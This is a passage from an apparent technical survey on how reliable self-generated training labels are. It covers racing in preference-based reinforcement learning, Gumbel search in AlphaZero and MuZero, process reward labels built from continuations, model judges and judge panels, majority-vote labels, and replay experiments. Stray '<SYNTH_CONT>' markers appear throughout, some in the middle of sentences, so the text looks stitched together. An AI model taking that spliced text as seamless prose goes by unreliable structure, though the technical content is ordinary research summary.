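| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 1.2 | 10.1 |

With more actions, a clear winner became rarer, and the methods that needed one succeeded less often. The method that used every clear pair kept roughly the same success rate. When Fürnkranz and colleagues trained the ranking model only on pairs that included a clear winner, it lost its advantage, so the improvement came from the extra pairs and not from the switch to a ranking model.

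But pairs from the same state aren't independent evidence. If one of nine actions has a lucky run, up to eight of its comparisons are too favourable to it at once.

Since a preference needs only two actions, another option is to evaluate just two random actions per state and visit more states. Experiments on the pendulum with five actions tested three versions of this. One used the same number of states as the full method, one used 2.5 times as many to keep the number of action evaluations equal, and one used ten times as many to keep the number of possible pairs equal. All versions did about equally well for a given number of preferences, but evaluating only two actions per state did worse for a given amount of simulation.

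The difference comes from the number of pairs. Ten action evaluations can cover all five actions in two states, which gives up to 20 pairs, or two actions in each of five states, which gives up to 5. Covering more states did not noticeably make each pair more useful, so it didn't make up for the lost pairs. When a judge scores language-model responses one at a time, each score can likewise be reused in several pairs, so eight scores give 28 pairs. A judge that compares responses directly needs a separate call for each pair.

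### Racing whole policies

The same problem arises when the candidates are entire policies. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel used an evolution strategy, which creates random variations of a policy, keeps the best few and repeats, and they used a race to decide which to keep. The limit on rollouts per policy started at 3 and could rise to at most 50. It rose by half after each race that ended undecided and fell by a third after each race that reached a decision. Early in training, when the variations differed a lot, short races were enough. Near the end, most races ran to the maximum.

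On the mountain car, racing succeeded in over 80% of trials with all nine settings tested. The same evolution strategy with a fixed number of rollouts reached that level with 18 of 32 settings, though these covered a wider range. In a version with noisy observations, tested with δ from 0.001 to 0.5, lower confidence (a larger δ) again sped up learning, because the early stages didn't need accurate rankings.

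No racing setting did well on a harder problem, steering a simulated swimmer made of four linked segments. Learning with racing was fast at first but then slowed. In comparison, 5 of 12 settings with a fixed number of rollouts succeeded in more than half of their trials. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspected that the maximum of 50 rollouts was too high, so that close races used up rollouts that could have been used for more generations of training.

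*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) describes a racing algorithm that requires only pairwise preferences between rollouts. Given n rollouts from each of two policies, it compares all n² pairs to estimate how often one policy's rollout beats the other's. The margin of error shrinks only as 1/√n because the n² comparisons reuse the same 2n rollouts. Preferences between policies can form cycles, so the algorithm ranks policies by how many others they beat. On artificial data with ten options, it used fewer samples than a Hoeffding race and was usually at least as accurate.

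Busa-Fekete and colleagues then applied the method to a simulation of cancer treatment, which Fürnkranz and colleagues had also used. The usual numerical reward for this task counts a patient's death as −60, an arbitrary figure. In the preference version, survival comes first. Between two survivors, one outcome is better only if it is at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. When they changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the preference-trained policies earned no more numerical reward than constant or random doses, but more patients survived under them than under any other method. Extra rollouts would have measured the numerical reward more precisely, but would not have made it a better measure of the real goal.

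For the numerical version of the race, Busa-Fekete and colleagues searched values of δ from 0.01 to 0.5 and chose 0.2. They suspected that very high certainty is unnecessary because later generations can correct a poor selection. The same could be true of a language model that generates and scores new responses at every step, but a fixed set of preference labels offers no such chance for correction.

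### Searching for a better move with few simulations

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind for Go, chess and shogi, also trains on comparisons it makes itself. A neural network gives each legal move a probability. The program then runs *simulations*, each of which explores a line of play and estimates its value. It trains the network to favor the moves it explored most. Go on the full 19×19 board has 362 possible actions, so a small number of simulations leaves most of them untried.

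*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows how a reasonable-looking search can make play worse. Suppose three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Moves drawn from the network have an average value of 0.2. If the program simulates only the two most probable moves and plays the better one, its move has a value of 0.

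Their solution adds a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each move a. The move with the highest total is then an exact random draw from the network's probabilities, and the m moves with the highest totals are a random draw of m different moves. The program simulates these m moves and plays the one with the highest

g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where π(a) is the network's probability, q(a) is the move's value and σ is any increasing function.

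Without the last term, σ(q(a)), the program would play a random draw from the network. Adding the term can replace that move only with one whose value is higher, so the chosen move is always at least as good as the random draw, however few moves the program simulates. In the example, two draws include the third move 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the average value rises from 0.20 to 0.49.

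The proof assumes correct values. When simulations are noisy, the program uses Sequential Halving to divide them among the m moves. With 16 moves and 200 simulations, each move gets about 3 simulations in the first round, and the two remaining moves get 25 each in the last. AlphaZero used a variant of UCB instead. In preliminary tests, Sequential Halving was easier to tune than two versions of UCB.

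Danihelka and colleagues made most of their comparisons with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of a game. On a 9×9 Go board, standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while their version learned reliably with 2. On the full-size board with 400 simulations, their version performed as well as standard MuZero or better, and the corresponding version of AlphaZero was competitive in chess.

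Eliminating weaker moves can't explain how the program learned with few simulations. On 9×9 Go, it sampled as many moves as it had simulations, up to 16, so with 2 simulations it tried two moves once each. It also learned with 2 simulations in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where no run with 18 or fewer simulations used Sequential Halving. Danihelka and colleagues credit the Gumbel sampling. With 200 simulations on 9×9 Go, the program learned more slowly when it started from only 4 moves.

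The experiments also showed that the program shouldn't rely too heavily on its value estimates. In the Atari game Beam Rider, where the program can't observe everything relevant, performance fell when σ gave the estimates too much weight compared with the network's own probabilities.

### Differences from language models

In the control problems, the policy could try every available action, so the best one was always among the candidates. A language model can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt, and on a hard prompt all the sampled responses may be wrong. The Go experiments are closer to this situation, and the proof behind them applies to any policy that assigns probabilities to its options. But if a biased judge supplies the values, choosing the apparent best option instead of the random draw can make the result worse.

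The control problems also had exact simulators, so the researchers could return to the same state as often as they liked. The reward was usually what they wanted to maximise. Mathematics problems nearly meet both conditions, because a model can restart from the same partial solution and a program can check the final answer. For open-ended responses, the judge's opinion may differ from the response's quality, just as the reward in the cancer simulation differed from survival.

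The tolerance for wrong labels is harder to transfer to language models. A network with ten hidden units that takes two numbers as input and chooses among three actions can memorise few individual mistakes, and nearby states usually have the same best action. A large language model can memorise far more, and two similar-looking prompts may need different answers. The control experiments make loose labels on many prompts worth trying, but they don't show what share of wrong labels a language model will tolerate.

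## Audits of how often self-generated labels are right

In the control problems, most wrong labels came from bad luck in the rollouts. When a language model produces its own labels, they can be wrong for other reasons too. Researchers measure how often the labels are wrong by comparing them with a trusted reference, usually human annotation or an answer key. The best way to spend samples also depends on how much of the error more samples would remove.

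### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* rates a step by the fraction of its continuations that succeed, written as M/N in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025). The model that writes the continuations is the *completer*. A *soft label* is the fraction M/N, while a *hard label* marks a step as acceptable if any continuation succeeds. Researchers use these labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution.

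Training such a network requires only the location of the first mistake, so a binary search can skip most of the steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* describes a method called OmegaPRM, which uses this search and stores every continuation in a tree. A stored continuation with a wrong answer contains a mistake to find, so the next search can start from it. The algorithm prioritizes wrong answers that follow from a promising partial solution, because the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step separately. The 15 million labels came from only 12,000 questions, or about 1,250 per question, so they are less useful than 15 million independent labels would be.

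Unlike checking every step, binary search can skip half of a solution because of one wrong label. If the first half is correct but none of its continuations succeeds, the search moves into that half and never checks the other. When each of eight continuations has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time.

Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by using more continuations on harder problems. They start with 16 continuations from the question alone and add more until more than 10 have succeeded. A problem that the completer solves half the time needs about 22, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs about 220. This keeps the standard error to at most about 30% of the success rate, however hard the problem is. They also start the binary search earlier in the solution on hard problems, where the first mistake tends to come sooner. Their procedure took 64% less computation than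 checking the steps in order.

### Recovering from a mistake

M/N estimates how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. A wrong step can have a high success rate because a good completer may fix the mistake, and a correct step on a hard problem can have a low one because the completer may fail later.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show a process reward model trained on hard labels scoring a wrong step high and a correct step low. One solution treated 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and the model gave that step 89 points out of 100. Another solution correctly converted 212 from base 3 to 23 in base 10, and the model gave that step 40.

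With hard labels, taking more continuations reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the completer succeeds 10% of the time after a correct step on a hard problem, and recovers 2% of the time after a wrong step on another problem:

| Continuations | Correct step gets the label "wrong" | Wrong step gets the label "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 15% |
| 16 | 19% | 28% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 73% |

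With enough continuations, every step from which recovery is possible at all gets the label "correct".

Soft labels don't have this problem, because M/N converges to the true success rate. But that rate depends on how hard the problem is. A correct step on a hard problem might have a success rate of 10%, while a wrong step on an easy problem might have 40% because the completer often recovers. No single cut-off classifies both correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question. If the completer solves the hard problem 10% of the time and the easy one 90%, the correct step gets 10/10 = 1 and the wrong step gets 40/90 = 0.44. They count a step as correct if this ratio is above 0.5, a threshold they chose after examining 1,000 human-labelled steps. Some steps that people had marked wrong had a ratio above zero, so an ordinary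 hard label would have accepted them.

Whether any of this counts as error depends on what the labels are for. If the only goal is for the same model to reach more right answers, the chance of success from each step is exactly the right thing to compare. The difficulty of the problem doesn't distort the comparison between two steps that continue the same partial solution, because they share it. This becomes a problem when the label is supposed to show which step is sound reasoning, or when the completer is much stronger or weaker than the model being trained.

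### Step labels against human annotation

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked hard labels against ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which people marked the first wrong step or found none. They ran eight continuations from each step and compared where the first mistake appeared to be with where people had marked it. The labels put the mistake in the wrong place in 56.2% of solutions when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the continuations and in 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

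Whether the completer placed the first mistake too early or too late depended on how well it could solve the problem. It tended to place the mistake too early on questions it rarely solved. Qwen, the stronger of the two completers, often placed it too late on questions it usually solved, though usually not by much, because it could recover from the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. Sampling more continuations would help with some of the early placements but make the late ones worse.

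Ding and colleagues reduced the noise without using a stronger model. They kept questions that the completer solved fairly often, divided each step's success rate by the success rate on the whole question, and used soft labels for the two steps before the apparent mistake. The noise ratio fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out hard questions, whose labels may still be noisy. They estimated the success rate on each question, a measure of its difficulty, from 64 or 128 full responses, and using 128 gave a better process reward model from the same number of training examples.

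Xie and colleagues checked labels for individual steps, rather than whole solutions, against PRM800K, a large collection of human-labeled solution steps. Across seven completers, hard labels agreed with the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps. Using a larger completer didn't fix this, as a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 67%. Labels stayed far from the human ones at every sampling budget they tried.

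Xie and colleagues then had another model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question, and they stopped counting the ones that did as successes. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%, which still leaves about three in ten labels wrong. The filter can only remove undeserved successes, so it can't fix the labels of correct steps that the completer failed to build on.

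In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 continuations from each step. They conclude that positive hard labels are least reliable on steps where only a few of the 16 continuations succeeded. Their evidence is indirect and comes from training on two subsets with similar shares of steps labelled as wrong (12.6% and 11.0%) but different average success rates (60% and 72%). The subset with the higher success rate gave better results on a human-annotated test.

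A calculation supports their conclusion for easy problems but not for hard ones. Suppose the completer succeeds 5% of the time after a wrong step. It then has a 37% chance of succeeding exactly once in 16 attempts. After a correct step on an easy problem, where it succeeds 60% of the time, that chance is about 1 in 100,000, so a single success is overwhelming evidence that the step is wrong. After a correct step on a hard problem, where it succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is 33%, so a single success is almost no evidence either way.

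This may explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight continuations per step and tried counting a step as correct only if more than one succeeded. The trained models got worse as the required number of successes rose. A stricter requirement removes some lucky recoveries, but it also rejects many correct steps on hard problems. Dividing by the question's success rate, as Sun and Ding do, avoids much of this trade-off.

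### Continuations, a judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, also compared three sources of step labels. They trained a process reward model on each source and tested how well it found the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions, but didn't measure how many labels were right. The score is F1, here the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one. The table lists the problem sets roughly from easy to hard.

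| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge with 72 billion parameters | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The comparison between continuations and the judge is the best controlled, because both methods labelled the same 860,000 responses. The human labels came from PRM800K and covered different responses. Their lead is more impressive because there were only 264,000 examples.

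Continuations gave the best labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the worst on the two hardest sets. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on continuations accepted 54% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if many correct steps on hard problems had no successful continuation.

The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the same models to pick the best of eight responses and counted correct final answers. Labels from continuations came first with 65.9%, followed by the judge's labels with 65.3% and human labels with 64.9%. The differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three (66.2%). Still, it makes sense that labels based on reaching the right answer are more useful for predicting right answers than for finding mistakes.

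Solutions fairly often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which can't be detected by checking the answer against a key. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 3,400 solutions have this flaw, and most of the 521 are for problems in the two hardest sets. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such cases too.

Comparing labels from two sources can also reveal errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only the roughly 40% of responses where the continuations and the judge agreed on the position of the mistake. One or both sources were therefore wrong on at least about 60% of the responses. A model trained on the responses they kept performed about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

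Researchers disagree about whether hard or soft labels are better. In the OmegaPRM experiments, a model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on their unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after they filtered for agreement with a judge. Differences in the data may explain some of this disagreement. OmegaPRM left out questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer, so a low success rate was more likely to mean a bad step. In Zhang and colleagues' filtered data, the judge had already agreed with each positive hard label, so replacing one with a soft label of 3/8 only added doubt about a step that was probably correct.

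### The model as its own judge

A model can also judge its own responses directly, as in *self-rewarding training*, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each one. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeats the process. The loop has no human review or answer key that would reveal a wrong label.

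Small models are poor judges when asked for a score. Ding and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored an F1 of 19.9 when prompted to find the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions. It accepted between 88% and 100% of the correct solutions, depending on the problem set, but found only 7% to 16% of the mistakes. Asking it again would help only if its rare objections were more often to wrong solutions than to right ones.

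Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, therefore used a different score for models of about 7 billion parameters, s(y) from the DPO loss, with the original model as the reference copy. They checked the resulting rankings against known correct rankings of the models' own responses, and also tested them on RewardBench, a public test in which a model picks the better of two responses. Accuracy was at most 70%.

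More samples can't reduce this error. The score is fixed for a given model and response, so recomputing it gives the same number. The label also always agrees with the model's current ranking, so if that ranking is wrong, training on the label strengthens the mistake.

Wang and colleagues looked for unreliable labels by comparing the rankings from successive versions of the model. In ordinary self-rewarding training with Llama-3, two successive versions agreed on both the best and the worst of five responses for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings. Their own method relies less on the labels when the versions disagree, and by the last iteration agreement had risen to 59%. Even then, the method ranked no more than 70% of pairs correctly, though this was more accurate than ordinary self-rewarding training.

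Larger judges do much better on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report ProcessBench F1 scores of 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in their comparison, and 87.9 for o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. Switching to a better judge helped far more here than repeated calls to the 7-billion-parameter model could have.

Some tasks remain hard even for much newer models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 expert-labeled pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A model that generated its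 own preference labels for research proposals would be training on labels little better than chance.

### When more votes make the label worse

An average accuracy of 70% doesn't tell us whether repeated votes will help. That depends on how the accuracy varies between pairs.

Take a pair on which the judge votes for the better response 40% of the time. One vote gives the wrong label 60% of the time. With a majority of n independent votes, where n is odd, the chance of a wrong label is

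P(wrong) = P(more than n/2 of n votes are wrong), where each vote is wrong with probability 0.6

which comes to 68% for 5 votes, 81% for 19 and 98% for 101. The label also looks more and more trustworthy. A typical result after 101 votes is 61 to 40 for the worse response. Someone who started with a flat prior on the judge's vote probability would then be 98% sure that the judge prefers the worse response. That is true, but it says nothing about which response is better. A sequential test doesn't help either. The rule that stops at a lead of four votes would choose the worse response 84% of the time.

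Two judges can both be right 70% of the time on average in different ways. One might be right 70% of the time on every pair, while the other is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Votes per pair | Judge right 70% on every pair | Uneven judge, all pairs | Uneven judge, easier pairs | Uneven judge, harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 80% | 40% |
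| 5 | 84% | 79% | 94% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 98% | 27% |
| 19 | 97% | 80% | 99.8% | 19% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 76% | over 99.9% | 2% |

For the uneven judge, about nine votes give the most accurate labels, and more votes make them less accurate. An audit can distinguish the two judges by using several calls per pair on a few hundred pairs with known answers, because the uneven judge will repeatedly favour the worse response on some of them. A single call per pair can't reveal this pattern. Iyengar's judges behaved like the uneven one on MATH-500, where using nine calls instead of one led them to accept more wrong answers.

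### Shared biases in panels of judges

Using several models as judges should help if they make different mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, list reasons why judges often make the same mistakes. Many judges favor responses in one position or their own responses, and models from the same family often vote alike. Even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and from similar human preferences.

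When a model judges two of its own responses, a general preference for its own work applies to both and cancels out. A preference for its most typical phrasing still affects the comparison, because one response will usually be more typical than the other.

Ba and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of judge panels with reference labels on five benchmarks. The last column shows the error rate for the half of verdicts that their method rates least risky.

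| Benchmark | What the judges decide | Judges | Majority wrong | Majority wrong, least risky half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Which response follows the instructions | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which response users prefer | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| MMLU | Which exam answer is correct | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| LLMEval² | Which response is better overall | 5 | 21% | 16% |
| HaluEval | Whether a response contains invented facts | 6 | 19% | 8% |

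If 17 judges voted independently and each had a 65% chance of being right on each item, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the majority was wrong 34% of the time. Either the judges were barely better than chance individually, or they made many of the same mistakes. Some of the disagreement may also come from the reference labels, since users' tastes differ.

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge voted for response A, but the reference label was B. A rule based only on the vote split would rank this verdict among the safest. Ba and colleagues' method flagged it because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the two responses.

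Their risk score uses no reference labels. It combines how close the panel's overall preference is to 50%, how poorly each judge's stated confidence fits what the other judges would predict, and, where the data allow, how much the preference changes when the order or the scoring instructions change. On Chatbot Arena, the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores had an error rate of 19.5%, compared with 25.2% for the least risky half when ranked by vote split alone. Judge calls with a different order or different instructions can expose errors that repeating the same question would miss. The score can't guarantee that a label is right, because it can't detect a bias that all the judges share under every condition. Methods that decide how many calls each pair receives have the same limit.

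### Votes among answers

If a question has a short final answer, a model can label it without a judge by answering it many times and taking the most common answer as the label. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on such labels. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, so training can use questions that have no answer key.

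Researchers often measure the accuracy of majority votes as a baseline for other methods. That accuracy is a direct estimate of how often these labels are right before any training. Each single answer in the table comes from one attempt, in which the model usually chooses the most probable word at each point.

| Questions | Model | Single answer right | Voted answer right | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
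| GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 90.6% | 64 |
| MATH500 | Gemini Pro | 51% | 67.2% | 64 |
| MATH500 | Phi-3-mini | 37.8% | 51.6% | 128 |
| MATH500 | Gemma 2 2B | 20.2% | 17.6% | 128 |
| OlympiadBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 24.7% | 8 |
| OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.6% | 43.0% | 8 |

The GSM8K and Gemini figures come from the OmegaPRM experiments, the Phi-3 and smaller Gemma figures from Sun and colleagues, and the OlympiadBench figures from Ding and colleagues. Voting helped most when the model already had a fair chance of being right. For the smallest model, 128 votes did worse than a single careful answer.

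With unlimited votes, the label would be the model's most probable answer, even if that answer falls short of a majority. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time, a large vote will almost always choose it when no other answer exceeds 10%, but will almost always choose a wrong answer that comes up 40% of the time. More votes remove only the error from an unlucky sample. On science questions from GPQA-Diamond, Ding and colleagues found that voting was right 33.8% of the time with one answer, 38.9% with four and 37.3% with eight.

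The rewards can be right much more often than the labels. Suppose the model gives 16 responses to a question. Three share the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other twelve all have different wrong answers. The label is wrong, so the three responses wrongly get a reward of 1 and the right one wrongly gets 0. But the other twelve correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are right. In general, when the label is wrong,

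share of rewards that are right = 1 − (share of responses matching the label) − (share with the right answer)

and when the label is right, all the rewards are right. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, eight votes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gave the wrong label for 55.6% of OlympiadBench questions. If all of those questions looked like the example, 86% of the rewards would still be right.

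That figure makes the training signal look better than it is. In the example, GRPO gives an advantage of +2.08 to each of the three responses with the common wrong answer and −0.48 to each of the other thirteen. It therefore reinforces only a wrong answer, and it discourages the one right response as much as the twelve other wrong ones. The twelve correct rewards discourage wrong answers, but they don't help the model distinguish the right answer from them.

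For 40.4% of the OlympiadBench questions, none of the eight sampled responses was right. These groups would be saturated and provide no training signal if they were scored with an answer key, but a voted label trains the model toward the most common wrong answer unless all eight responses agree.

In the example with 16 responses, the leading answer had only 3 votes, which is at least a warning. A rule that abstains when the vote is too scattered, like the one in *BARS*, would probably drop that question. But it would keep a question on which 13 of the 16 responses gave the same wrong answer and the other three were right. Every reward would then be wrong, and each of the three right responses would get an advantage of −2.08, by far the largest in magnitude in the group.

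## Replays on stored judgements and answers

An audit can show how often labels are wrong, but not which way of allocating the budget would have produced fewer errors. To compare allocation methods, researchers often run a *replay*. They collect and store many evaluations of each item, then draw one at random from the store whenever a method requires another evaluation of that item. One set of model calls is then enough to test any number of methods and budgets. All the methods are subject to the same noise, and averaging over many runs removes most of the effect of chance.

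Replays measure labels and estimates, so they can't show whether better labels make a better model. A method could remove many errors on near ties and still make little difference to training, or it could raise label accuracy by dropping the prompts the model most needed. Selection experiments that make live calls but train nothing have the same limitation. The store also goes out of date as soon as training changes the model that wrote the responses.

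Reusing stored samples can also distort the result. Bae measured the distortion for three neural networks that propose routes for travelling-salesman problems. Each problem had a fixed pool of 800 routes, so Bae could calculate the effect of dividing samples among problems exactly. Compared with an equal split, the best division reduced the total *optimality gap*, the extra length compared with a near-optimal route, by 1.1% to 1.6%. A common shortcut is to estimate the benefit of more samples from random reorderings of the pool, then choose and score the division on those same estimates. This shortcut produced an estimated reduction of 2.2% to 2.6%, because the chosen division gives more samples to problems whose estimated benefit is too high. Choosing on one half of the pool and scoring on the other produced an estimate of only 0.2% to 0.5%.

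An exact formula avoids the random reorderings. When responses are simply right or wrong, and c of the m stored responses are right, a random selection of k of them includes at least one right response with probability

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 right responses among 16, a selection of 4 includes a right one 73% of the time.

### Giving noisy scores more judge calls

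Saha and colleagues used a replay to test a rule for dividing judge calls among K responses. If response i has score variance σᵢ² and has had nᵢ calls, its average score has a squared standard error of σᵢ²/nᵢ. Their rule, ROBIN, always gives the next call to the response for which this is largest. After B calls, response i has received about

nᵢ = B · σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

of them, and every average has the same standard error, √(Σσⱼ²/B). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error among the K averages is at most √(2·ln(2K/δ)) times this.

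Suppose nine responses have a variance of 0.25 and a tenth has a variance of 4. With 100 calls, an equal split leaves the noisy response with a standard error of 0.63. ROBIN gives it 64 calls and each of the others 4, so all ten standard errors are 0.25. An equal split would need 640 calls to get the noisy response down to 0.25. The ratio between the two totals is the largest variance divided by the average variance, here 6.4, so both methods need the same number of calls when all the responses are equally noisy.

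ROBIN requires the variances to be known. A second version, ROBIN-HOOD, first estimates them by making the same number of calls on every response, then applies the same rule with an upper confidence bound in place of each variance.

For the replay, Saha and colleagues took 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. They collected 30 ratings of each response from two small judges on each of four attributes. The table gives the largest error, in points, among the 1,000 average scores, averaged over repeated runs.

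| Judge | Attribute | Equal split, 50,000 calls | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 calls | Equal split, 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complexity | 0.385 | 0.324 | 0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness | 0.420 | 0.296 | 0.310 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | 0.383 | 0.314 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verbosity | 0.523 | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
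| GPT-4.1 nano | Helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 |

Saha and colleagues conclude that their method reaches the same worst-case error as an equal split with about half the calls. Using half the calls, the method has slightly lower error than the equal split in four of the eight rows and 6% to 22% higher error in the other four.

The warm-up took about 20 calls per response. When it was shortened to about 11, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 calls the advantage over an equal split had disappeared. One likely cause is an estimated variance of zero. If a judge rates a response 4 on 90% of calls and 2 on the rest, the first 11 ratings will all be 4 about 31% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the rule gives that response no more calls, and its average stays 0.2 points too high. With 20 calls, this happens 12% of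 the time. The proof requires about 400 warm-up calls per response at this scale, so it doesn't cover the experiment.

These budgets also average 50 or 100 calls per response, while the store holds only 30 ratings of each. The replay can reuse those ratings, but it can't produce a rare score that isn't among them. A score that the judge gives on 2% of calls is missing from a set of 30 ratings more than half the time.

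Estimating every score equally well can conflict with finding the best response. Suppose three responses have true scores of 8, 7.5 and 3, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. With 50 calls, ROBIN gives 40 to the weakest response, because its scores are the noisiest, and 5 to each of the others. It then puts the top two in the wrong order 13% of the time, compared with 2% for an equal split. Dropping the weakest response after every response has had 5 calls, and dividing the rest between the other two, reduces the error rate to 0.9%. ROBIN is better suited to a training method that uses every score, such as GRPO with a noisy judge, than to one that needs only a winner.

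The target is also the judge's own average, so more calls can't remove the judge's biases, although they did raise the correlation with human ratings. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found a similar limit for majority votes. The error rate of a vote among GPT-4 or Llama-3.3-70B judges stayed about level as they added judges, but it would have fallen if the judges' errors had been independent.

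### Stopping a vote among answers

When the label is the most common answer to a question, the budget depends on when to stop sampling answers. Liu and colleagues' sequential rule tracks the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. In the version they recommend for small budgets, sampling continues until this gap, minus two standard errors, exceeds a threshold, and then until there is a short run of identical answers. The rule then returns the most common answer overall. If the gap hasn't passed the threshold after a set number of samples, the rule abstains unless the remaining budget could settle the question.

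They first tested the rule on artificial distributions of ten answers, with at most 200 samples per question. With a gap of 0.8, it took 14 samples on average and made no errors, and with a gap of 0.4 it took about 39. With a gap of 0.05, it abstained about 85% of the time, but 23% of the answers it gave were wrong.

When the gap was 0.05 or less, a majority vote over all 200 samples was wrong 21% to 33% of the time, while Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving were wrong 35% to 44% of the time. Eliminating answers helps little here because nobody can direct the model's next sample to a particular answer. Dropping an answer therefore frees no samples for the others, and a decision based on early counts is less reliable than one based on all of them.

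Liu and colleagues then replayed 16 stored answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 160 questions, 80 from GSM8K and 80 from MATH. The table includes early-stopping self-consistency, an older rule that stops sampling once several consecutive answers agree (three in this replay).

| Rule | GSM8K right | GSM8K samples | MATH right | MATH samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 answers | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |
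| Always 8 answers | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% | 8 |
| Stop when three agree | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, never abstaining | 88.8% | 7.7 | 73.8% | 11.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, abstaining | 93.8% of the 81% answered | 6.2 | 82.5% of the 50% answered | 7.8 |

The full version of the newer rule used 22% fewer samples on GSM8K than always taking 8 answers. The older rule saved far more, matching the accuracy of 16 answers with 73% fewer samples on GSM8K and 62% fewer on MATH. Unlike the older rule, the newer one can abstain. On MATH it dropped 40 questions, of which the full vote would have labelled 26 correctly and 14 wrongly. This reduced the share of wrong labels from 26% to 17.5%. With only 80 questions in each set, chance could explain the improvement in accuracy.

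One version has proven error limits, but it needs nearly 2,000 samples before it can stop early on a gap of 0.4. None of the results on stored answers have that guarantee.

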